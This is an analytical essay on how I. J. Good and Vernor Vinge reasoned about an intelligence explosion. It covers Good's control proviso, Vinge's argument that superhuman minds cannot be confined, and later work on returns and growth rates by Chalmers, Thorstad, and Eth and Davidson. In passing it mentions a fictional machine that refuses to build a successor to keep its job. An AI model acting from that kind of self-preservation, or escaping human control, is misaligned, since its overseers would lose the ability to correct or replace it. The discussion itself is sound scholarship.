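# From "the last invention" to "the end of the human era": how I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge drew opposite conclusions from the intelligence explosion

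## Two texts: Good in 1965 and Vinge in 1993

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines cleverer than people design machines cleverer than themselves, which do the same in turn. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in a 1965 paper and argued that human survival depended on building the first such machine early. In 1993 the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge accepted most of it but concluded that an intelligence explosion would end the human era, possibly through human extinction. By 1998 Good had also come to expect extinction.

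### Good before the paper

Irving John Good (1916–2009) grew up in London, where his father, an immigrant from Russian-ruled Poland, dealt in antique jewellery. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and was the county's chess champion in 1939. Good described his wartime work in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996). On 27 May 1941 he arrived at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and joined Alan Turing's team, which was working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. His work was largely statistical. Turing's method added up small weights of evidence for and against a hypothesis, and Good found a way of rounding the scores that he thought must have halved the work. In 1943 he moved to the mathematician Max Newman's section, which used machines to attack a German teleprinter cipher. There he worked with Colossus, arguably the first large electronic computer. He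 and Turing also discussed whether a machine could be intelligent, and how one might play chess.

Turing later wrote about the subject himself, predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this prediction in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI.

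After the war Good lectured in mathematics and electronic computing at Manchester. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he then worked at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency, from 1948 to 1959, at the Admiralty Research Laboratory until 1962, and at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation that works for the government, until 1964. He spent the next three years at Oxford and in 1967 moved permanently to Virginia Polytechnic Institute. He told Banks almost nothing about GCHQ, saying it was better not to.

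In 1958/59 Good spent a few weeks as a consultant at IBM, a job that led to his 1965 paper. His tasks included evaluating the Perceptron, a network of artificial neurons devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would learn to sort shapes through reward and correction, without a programmer defining a square or a circle. Good was lukewarm about the results in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the printed form of a lecture he gave at IBM on 17 December 1958. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, his publications made it hard to tell what the experiments had found, and Good had only a rumour to go on for the squares and circles. He listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's contributions, but he thought the general line of work was worth pursuing.

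On the last page of the report's text, Good wrote that once a machine is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will then occur. He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and that nobody would need to work. The outcome could be "a Utopia or … the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines dealt with the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good had therefore raised the possibility of extermination in print six years before the paper that Vinge quoted. Muehlhauser dates the idea of the intelligence explosion from this report, although Good, when listing his earlier statements of it, went back to a book review he had written in 1951.

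### The paper of 1965

The Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb on how groups of brain cells might store ideas prompted Good to write at length. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) appeared in volume 6 of the series *Advances in Computers*, but in a footnote Good traced it to two earlier talks. He gave one in October 1962, at a conference on "biocommunications" at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other in January 1963, at the winter meetings of the electrical engineers' institute, the IEEE. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and the slightly amended published version in May 1964. He was at the Institute for Defense Analyses for most of this period and thanked a typist there, though the title page gives his Oxford address.

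Most of the paper is about the brain, because Good expected the first very clever machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. He modified Hebb's theory into what he called a subassembly theory, and wrote long sections on communication, meaning, recall and the statistics of information retrieval. The intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning, in a section about money, where Good wanted to show what such an extremely expensive machine would be worth.

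Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded, in his best-known sentence, that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is *Good's proviso*, and much of the disagreement with Vinge depends on it.

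Some forty-five pages later, in his conclusions, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He described these conclusions as primarily his own opinions. He also found it curious that so few people outside science fiction had made the point about the last invention, and added that it "is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

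### Vinge before the talk

Vinge came to the subject through science fiction. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also published stories. One of the earliest, "Bookworm, Run!", about a direct link between brain and computer, appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. Norwescon (2009), a science-fiction convention where he was guest of honour, lists "True Names" (1981) and the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) among his main works. The interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke also mentions two Hugo-nominated novels from the 1980s, *The Peace War* and *Marooned in Realtime*. *A Fire Upon the Deep* won the award.

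Vinge first used his term for the event, "technological singularity", in 1982, on a scientific panel that he recalled in a January 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*. It struck him on the panel that a machine of human intelligence would very soon make things very different, and that because people would no longer supply the creative drive, what came next would be "in some sense unknowable". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces part of the interview in its *Singularity* entry.

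In January 1983 Vinge put the idea into a column of about 900 words in the popular science magazine *Omni*. He calls this column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column, he announced that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He reported that the idea already troubled some science-fiction writers because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

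### The talk of 1993 and its versions

Vinge set out the idea in full ten years after the column, at the VISION-21 Symposium of 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the meeting, and NASA included the text in the proceedings. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) began by forecasting that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He then wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He went on to ask in the abstract whether anyone can avoid such progress and, if not, whether people can steer events so as to survive. The subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, presupposes that this era will arrive.

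Vinge calls the creation of greater-than-human intelligence *the Singularity* because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His *superhuman intelligence* covers more than Good's machine. It includes computers, networks together with their users, people joined closely to computers, and people with biologically improved minds. The *human era* is the time when humans are the leading intelligence on Earth, and the *Post-Human era* is whatever comes after.

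The essay circulates in several versions, which differ in what they include about Good. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is somewhat shorter than the original symposium text and has no abstract, so it lacks the sentence about the human era ending. It keeps the long quotation from Good but omits a later remark in which Vinge described another author's plan for safely confined machines as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". An anthology reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), includes comments that Vinge added in 2003. The original symposium text has the most material on Good and is the best version to compare with the 1965 paper.

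Vinge quoted the paragraph containing Good's definition, the explosion and the proviso, followed by an ellipsis and the forecast from Good's conclusions. The ellipsis omits everything Good wrote about the brain, along with his remarks on what the machine would be worth and on the chance that people would become redundant. The quotation also leaves out Good's opening sentence, about human survival. Vinge wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". That is fair as a comment on the lines he quoted, but it does not hold for the IBM report of 1959, which explicitly mentions extermination. Vinge's list of thirty sources includes neither that report nor anything by Turing.

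### How Vinge came to Good, and to von Neumann

By his own account, Vinge had held the central idea of his 1993 essay for about a decade before he looked for people who had held it earlier, which suggests that the essay did not begin as a revision of Good's paper. In the *Locus* interview, as the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes it, he described the panel and the *Omni* column first, then the invitation from NASA in "'92 or '93" and an essay in which he "also tried to look at precursors".

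The account does not settle how much Vinge owed to Good. In the interview, Vinge acknowledged that others had discussed such ideas before 1982. A note to the 1993 essay also records his "clear recollection" of hearing, sometime in the 1960s, about Good's "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge could not find the source and asked readers for help. So at least one of Good's ideas about higher and lower minds had reached him long before the panel. The intelligence explosion may have reached him too, directly or through other people's fiction, but these texts don't show whether it did. Saying that Vinge "kept" or "dropped" one of Good's premises therefore only compares their arguments and does not imply that he developed his by revising Good's.

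The precursor Vinge talked about in that interview was the mathematician John von Neumann. In the memorial *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark takes up one sentence, between von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science and a passage about his sense of humour.

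Vinge wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but Ulam's sentence sums up a conversation and does not attribute the phrase "essential singularity" to either speaker. The phrase comes from the theory of functions, where it means a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it approaches no limit, finite or infinite. On the next page, Ulam compared von Neumann's way of forecasting political events to "analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Nobody can continue a function through an essential singularity, so the phrase is an exact image of a future that cannot be extrapolated, which is close to what Vinge meant by discarding one's models.

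Even so, Vinge thought von Neumann's idea was "not quite the same thing" as his own. He read Ulam as saying that von Neumann had in mind ordinary technical progress that becomes too fast to follow. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was the creation of a mind greater than a human one. Without that, he expected technology to produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", a future he associated with Gunther Stent's book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), whose subtitle refers to the end of progress.

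By that test, Good is much the closer predecessor. His paper describes both the superhuman mind and the mechanism by which one such mind leads to the next. It even includes some of the unknowability. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later machines, and Good asked on his first page, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### The argument in five steps

Neither man numbered his premises. Set out in order, the argument they share, and the place where they part, look like this.

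1. **Such a machine can be built.** Good thought it more likely than not before 2000. Vinge widened the claim from a machine to any superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

2. **It improves itself or its successors.** Good derived this from his definition, because designing machines is one of the things an ultraintelligent machine does better than people. Vinge saw "no reason" why faster progress should not include the making of still more intelligent beings, on a still shorter time scale.

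3. **Humans are left behind.** Good said so in half a sentence. Vinge compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth, with people now in the position of the other animals.

4. **It can, or cannot, be controlled.** Good made control a condition and hoped that the machine itself would explain how to meet it. Vinge argued that confining such a mind is "intrinsically impractical", and that rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it inferior to rivals without them.

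5. **The result is rescue, or the end of the human era.** Good expected the machine to give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, while admitting that people might become redundant. Vinge listed physical extinction as one possibility and doubted that it was the most frightening.

The first three steps do not settle whether anyone survives. A person could accept all of them and side with either man, because a cleverer being might still look after the people it surpassed. The fourth step settles more, but not everything, because a machine beyond human control might still be kind, as Vinge allowed. He also relied on a premise absent from Good's paragraph. He wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, and a government that forbids one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. Good had the opposite worry,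 because he doubted that anyone would put up the money.

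## Machines that design better machines: the step Vinge kept

Vinge disagreed with Good about control and survival, but he accepted the second of the five steps, in which a very intelligent machine leads to a more intelligent one. Good presented this step as a short deduction, and some parts of it are much stronger than others.

### What the deduction establishes

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes the ability to design machines better than any engineer can, so he needed no theory of intelligence to conclude that such a machine would have this ability.

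If a machine designs better than any engineer, it does not immediately follow that it can improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing step. The first such machine designs better than the people who designed it, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any they can. Since they designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The argument holds unless the machine is already at the upper limit of possible intelligence. Chalmers saw little reason to think that humans are close to any such limit, though a machine far above them would be closer.

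Good concluded that because the first machine "could design even better machines," there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This deduction has a gap, because his premises leave open how much better each machine is and how long it takes to arrive. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a series in which the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one that is 5% more intelligent, which designs one that is 2.5% more intelligent, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer and the series never ends, yet the gains compound to only about 21%. The time between generations is also unspecified, and could be a day or a century.

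Good also went from saying what the machine could do to saying what would happen. He noticed this step, and mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought this problem could be overcome, since an egotistical machine could still improve itself gradually, "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment.

One of Good's conclusions, that human intelligence would be left far behind, holds despite the gap in his argument. It follows from his definition alone, because the first ultraintelligent machine already far surpasses everyone. The explosion only determines how much further behind people fall.

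In his 1959 IBM report, Good thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, "only a very short transition period" would separate a world with no very good machine from a world with a great many exceedingly good ones. He recommended simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. But designers would cross this threshold only once, and its existence does not show how quickly improvements would follow each other afterward.

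### Bowden's objection

In August 1962 the British physicist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. In his 1965 paper, Good took the remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that it would be uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary intellectual abilities, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could do so could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

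Good's deduction starts from a machine far above the human level, so the argument needs this guess about cost to get there from a machine that merely equals a person. Good gave no calculation for the guess. The nearest thing to a reason is the 1959 idea of a critical size. If intelligence rises steeply once a brain is large enough, a little more money might buy much more intelligence. "Fairly probable" is also much weaker than "unquestionably", and the whole argument from a human-level machine to the explosion can be at most fairly probable.

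Chalmers gives a better answer to Bowden, though without mentioning him. He asks whether the method that produces human-level intelligence is *extendible*, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Reproduction is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, having better sex will not necessarily make our babies geniuses. Nor is brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain on a computer, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. But ordinary programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved. A machine is therefore preferable to Bowden's usual method because engineers can keep working on it. Whether double the money is enough depends on the kind of machine.

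### Vinge's shorter time scale

Vinge reached the same step without a definition, by arguing that still more intelligent beings could follow the first "on a still-shorter time scale". The time scale is his addition to Good's paragraph. His first superhuman intelligence only has to exceed people, whereas Good's far surpasses them, so Vinge needed later generations to account for more of the gain in intelligence.

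Vinge supported the claim with an analogy. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works, because "the world acts as its own simulator" and a variation succeeds or fails in the actual environment. People can simulate the world in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals.

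The analogy makes a large jump in speed believable, since one has happened before, but it is weaker support for a series of jumps, each quicker than the last. Human thought overtook natural selection once, and people did not then redesign their own brains every few generations. The analogy also implies a limit, because a faster mind still has to test in the real world anything that nobody can simulate accurately, such as whether a drug is safe or a new manufacturing process works, and wait for the result.

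Vinge described how the runaway might fail. People would have very powerful computers, he wrote, but hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because they could not automate the complex design work it required. In 2005 he suggested a mechanism, half as a joke, under the heading of Murphy's Law defeating Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). He proposed that the maximum possible effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what the software could do.

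Vinge was vague about how long the runaway would take. In 1993 he cited Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which the major changes take hours. By 2005 he distinguished a soft takeoff, lasting years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers set out to find exactly what a person must deny in order to reject the explosion. He writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

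1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers made the time limits generous. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. It could be a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest among humans or machines. Good's story of the reluctant machine gives an example. Chalmers did not count every obstacle as a defeater, because that would reduce the argument to the empty claim that the explosion will happen unless something stops it. If machines turn out to lack the capacity to design better ones, that makes a premise false and does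 not count as a defeater.

The second premise depends on extendible methods, as in the answer to Bowden. The third contains Good's deduction, which Chalmers turned into a proof by induction. He defines δ as the amount by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator in intelligence, and counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. If every machine can create a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, enough generations will lead to AI++. Because δ is fixed, the shrinking series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% does not meet this condition.

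Chalmers closes the gap in Good's argument with an assumption he calls the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis has to hold only for some type of machine that people can build, and only for the generations between AI+ and AI++. For example, a hundredfold gain at 10% a generation takes 49 generations.

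His argument also does not require a general quantity called intelligence, which many researchers doubt exists. Suppose some narrower capacity, such as programming ability, amplifies itself, so that better programmers build still better programmers. That capacity will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it. The argument does not establish whether the abilities people care about will rise with it. Chalmers thought scientific ability might well do so, but was less hopeful about happiness.

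Chalmers took the explosion seriously but did not treat it as certain. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but that a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention was more likely to stop the process. He also quoted Good's paragraph without its proviso, so his three premises concern only whether superhuman machines will arrive, not whether anyone can control them.

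### How long the generations take

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines get faster without necessarily getting cleverer. He quotes a short version of the argument for a speed explosion, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later disowned. In this argument, computing speed doubles with every two years of work, measured in time as the workers experience it. Once the workers are machines running on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on.

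These times add up to a finite total, even though there are infinitely many of them. If the first generation takes 24 months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before it, the total in months is

24 + 24q + 24q² + … = 24/(1 − q), provided that q is less than 1.

Yudkowsky's series has q = 0.5 and adds up to 48 months. With q = 0.9, the total is 240 months, or twenty years. If q is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit.

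A hundredfold gain, however, takes only 49 generations at 10% each, not infinitely many. The last column below gives the time for those 49 generations.

| Fraction q | Endless generations | 49 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1 | no finite limit | 98 years |
| 1.1 | no finite limit | about 2,100 years |

With q = 1 there is no singularity in the mathematical sense, but people would still face machines a hundred times more capable within a century. A small change in q, from 0.9 to 1.1, makes the difference between twenty years and two thousand. Good's deduction is compatible with every row of the table.

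The same point can be put as an equation for continuous growth:

dI/dt = k·I^m

Here I is the intelligence of the best machine, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, k sets the general pace, and the exponent m determines how strongly that rate depends on current intelligence.

When m is 0, intelligence has no effect on the rate, so growth is linear. When m is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up in absolute terms, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When m is exactly 1, growth is exponential. The solution is I = I₀·e^(kt), where I₀ is the starting level, so every doubling takes the same time and I is finite on every date.

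When m is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. For m = 2 the solution is I = I₀/(1 − k·I₀·t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(k·I₀). Mathematicians call this growth hyperbolic. If a generation means a doubling, the fraction in the table is q = 2^(1 − m). So m = 2 gives Yudkowsky's halving series, m of about 1.15 gives q = 0.9, and m = 1 gives q = 1.

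Vinge called the change an "exponential runaway". Taken literally, that means m = 1, and growth never reaches infinity in finite time. It also fits badly with his "still-shorter time scale", which requires m above 1 if each generation improves on the last by the same proportion. He was probably using "exponential" loosely, to mean very fast. His name for the event, "singularity", does not depend on the value of m. In 2005 he explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

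Chalmers points out that finite energy and the laws of physics would prevent real machines from becoming infinitely intelligent, and that the equations show at most that speed and intelligence might rise towards the physical limits. Even with an exponent of m = 2, if k is very small the runaway could take centuries to become noticeable, so someone can accept the feedback without expecting a hard takeoff.

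### Diminishing returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated Good's step as an open question about how much additional intelligence a machine gains by reinvesting the intelligence it has. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns so that people could see which historical observations contradict it.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that history contradicts the optimistic curves. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls that prediction extraordinary and says it needs correspondingly strong evidence.

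Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. For semiconductors, the research effort needed for each doubling of the number of transistors rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Machines would fish in the same pond, and cleverer researchers would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

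Thorstad finds little evidence against this in Chalmers. Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that Alan Turing had a relatively small advantage in design capacity over an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy improvements. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. Both criticisms are fair, and the example shows only that high returns are possible, not that they last.

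Declining productivity does not by itself prevent an explosion, though. Research gets harder as machines improve, but if the machines do the research, the amount of research grows too. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty or the amount of research grows faster. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) express this as a single number, r, which is how many times the software doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. If the effort comes from the software itself, in proportion to its quality, the growth equation follows with m = 2 − 1/r. Growth is exponential when r is 1, faster than exponential when r is above 1, and slower when r is below 1.

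In Thorstad's semiconductor example, research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, which is a little over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period. The industry therefore got roughly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort, which makes r about 5 and m about 1.8. If the chips had supplied the research, in proportion to their number of transistors, the result would have been a runaway despite falling productivity. Thorstad uses the same figures to argue against even exponential growth in intelligence, but that argument needs his further claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than the number of transistors.

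For AI software, Eth and Davidson concluded from past gains in algorithmic efficiency that r could well be above 1, but their wide range of uncertainty also includes values below 1. If the first doubling took 24 months, then with an r of 1.2 the infinite series of doublings would take about eighteen years in total, while with an r of 0.8 each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the one before.

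Their estimates measure how much software improved when human researchers put in more work. The researchers were also getting more computing power for their experiments during those years, so some of the improvement may have come from that and not from their ideas. The estimates also cannot show that r will stay where it is as the easy gains run out. Eth and Davidson consider two other things that could slow machines down however clever they were: the computing power that experiments consume and the time it takes to train a new model.

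### Bottlenecks, ceilings and scales

Thorstad calls brakes like these bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit, but not the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Mining materials, building factories and generating power all take time, and a delay in any one of them can hold back the rest.

This is a good argument against an explosion that takes hours or days, but a much weaker one against large changes over a few years. Tenfold faster research would still fit a century of progress into ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress over just a few years. To fit a century into five years, machines would have to speed up 95% of the work enormously, including work in laboratories and factories, but progress would not have to become infinitely fast.

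Physical limits raise a similar problem. Thorstad notes that the best circuits now use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and that heat and the cost of new factories are also slowing progress. Such limits show that growth must end, but not that it must end near the human level. But he is right that people often mistake the first part of a curve for the whole. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model of world population that reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, the population is a little over eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

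Thorstad's most difficult objection for Good and Vinge is that huge gains in computing hardware have brought much smaller gains in intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Vinge had imagined a similar logarithmic law in 2005 as a way for the Singularity to fail.

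How bad this is depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic: a 400-point lead means an expected score about ten times the opponent's, whatever the players' level. If a player's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against its former self therefore grow exponentially. Chalmers had already conceded that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on another, so the shape of a curve alone can't settle the dispute.

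Some facts do not depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Whether each new machine takes less time to design than the one before does not depend on the scale either. The most useful evidence about Good's step is therefore how much AI speeds up the work of building the next AI, rather than how intelligent people judge the machines to be.

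Scaling laws do not supply that evidence. They relate a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, to its size, its data and the computing power used in training. Thorstad cites them to support his case because the usual versions fall short even of the proportionality that Chalmers needs. But these laws describe what developers gain by putting more into training, regardless of whether people or machines do the research.

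Loss could fall faster because of more computing power, better data, new ideas from human researchers, or work by the models themselves, and only the last is a machine designing a better machine. Loss also measures how well a model predicts text, and its ability to design may not improve in proportion. To estimate m or q, researchers would need to know how much longer the same work takes without AI, and whether that difference grows with each new generation of models.

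## Why Good thought human survival needed the machine

Good's deduction leaves open whether people should want an intelligence explosion, even if one is possible. Good wanted one, and he gave his reason in the first sentence of the 1965 paper, before he had defined anything: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

The sentence contains two claims, that people will not survive without the machine and that somebody has to build it soon. Good defended neither directly, so readers have to piece his argument together from a few remarks in the paper and from his earlier and later writing.

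### A danger without a name

Good doesn't say in the paper's introduction what threatens the human race. In his second sentence he turns to the need to understand the brain, which is his subject for most of the paper. A little further down he predicts that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." In Greek drama the *deus ex machina* was a god whom stagehands lowered by crane to settle a plot that the characters could not, so the phrase fits a machine that comes to the rescue.

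Good's section on the machine's value comes closest to explaining why human survival depends on it. He writes that ultraintelligent machines will create social problems but might also be able to solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". "Microbes" presumably means disease, and "men" could mean war, poverty, pollution or bad government. Good called all of these social problems, which is a mild term for something that might cause human extinction.

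Good was a little more specific about what the machines would do in a chapter he wrote for *The Scientist Speculates*, a book he edited in 1962. They "could even make useful political and economic suggestions", and he thought they would have to, mostly to repair damage they had done themselves. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the cheap robots they designed would put people out of work.

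Good had already described the explosion in his 1959 IBM report, but he did not suggest there that people would die out without the machine.

Good described the intelligence explosion before he argued that human survival depended on building the machine. Between the lecture of December 1958 and the paper, he made his case for building it much stronger and his description of the downside much milder. In 1959 he wrote of "the extermination of the human race", but in the paper he wrote only that the human race might become redundant.

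### The Cold War reading

Most readers now assume that Good was thinking of nuclear war. The best evidence is a short autobiographical note that Good wrote in the third person more than thirty years later, in 1998, for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. In it he quoted his opening sentence and described it as "his words during the Cold War", just before withdrawing it. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat printed the passage in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, after Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him a copy.

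Good's remark dates the sentence to the Cold War. It also suggests that the Cold War influenced the sentence, since he otherwise had little reason to mention it. But he did not write that nuclear war was the danger he had meant.

Barrat writes that Good felt humanity was beset by "the nuclear arms race, pollution, war, and so on", but gives no source for the list. Later he suggests, more cautiously, that Good "might have been thinking" about problems of the early 1960s, such as Soviet hostility, the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy's murder and the fighting in Southeast Asia. Good dated his talks and drafts in a footnote, so readers can check which of these events happened early enough to have influenced him.

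| Date | Good's work | Events |
|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | Lecture at IBM, with the explosion but no survival claim | |
| October 1962 | First talk, in Los Angeles | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| January 1963 | Second talk, at the IEEE meetings | |
| April 1963 | First draft of the paper | |
| November 1963 | | Assassination of President Kennedy |
| May 1964 | Slightly amended final version | |
| March 1965 | | First American combat troops land in Vietnam |

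Kennedy died seven months after Good finished his first draft. Good could have added the opening sentence while amending the draft, but nothing in the text connects it with the assassination. The war in Southeast Asia had begun, but the United States entered it on a large scale only after Good had completed the paper. The timing of the missile crisis does fit, because it happened in the same month as the first talk. None of these events can explain the idea of the explosion itself, which Barrat treats as a product of the 1960s. He dates Good's work on the Perceptron to 1960, but Good had given his lecture at IBM two years earlier.

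Barrat also sees a link with Bletchley Park. If a computing machine had helped to defeat one mortal threat in the 1940s, Good might naturally have looked to a much better machine to defeat the next. A close friend, the statistician Golde Holtzman, told Barrat that the subjects that moved Good were the Second World War, the Holocaust and the treatment of Turing. This makes the link psychologically plausible, but Barrat admits that the codebreaking did not lead directly to the paper.

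Good's employers are better evidence. He had spent fourteen years at GCHQ and the Admiralty before he wrote most of the paper at an American institute for defence research. He would have known about Soviet missiles without reading about them in a newspaper. But this shows only that he knew about the missiles, and he may have been worried about a different danger.

*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), his next long treatment of the subject, does address war between states. In it he repeated his forecast of an ultraintelligent machine, now "within a few decades", and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", which would rest on computerised cooperation between countries. The name plays on "press-button war", a common phrase at the time for a war of nuclear missiles. By 1970 he hoped that computers would help to prevent such a war, although this kind of cooperation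 might not require an ultraintelligent machine.

In the same paper Good stressed the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine as well as its promise, and suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers. The 1959 report had already mentioned extermination, although a history of the subject on the discussion site LessWrong credits him with the first explicit statement of the risk in 1970. His suggestion that people organise in advance was new. In 1959 he had left the matter to whoever gave the machines their aims, and in 1965 he had hoped that the machine would explain how to control it.

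Given the 1998 note, the timing and the 1970 proposal, the opening sentence most likely refers to nuclear war, though this is an inference. The 1965 argument does not depend on this reading, because it applies to any danger that is large enough to threaten human survival and that a very intelligent machine could remove.

### A million Keyneses

Good put a number on what was at stake to justify the machine's cost. He started from a published estimate that the British economist John Maynard Keynes, whose theories had changed how governments deal with unemployment, had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine was by definition worth far more than one clever man. Since it would also give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, Good thought it might not be extravagant to value it at a *megakeynes*, a million times the value of Keynes.

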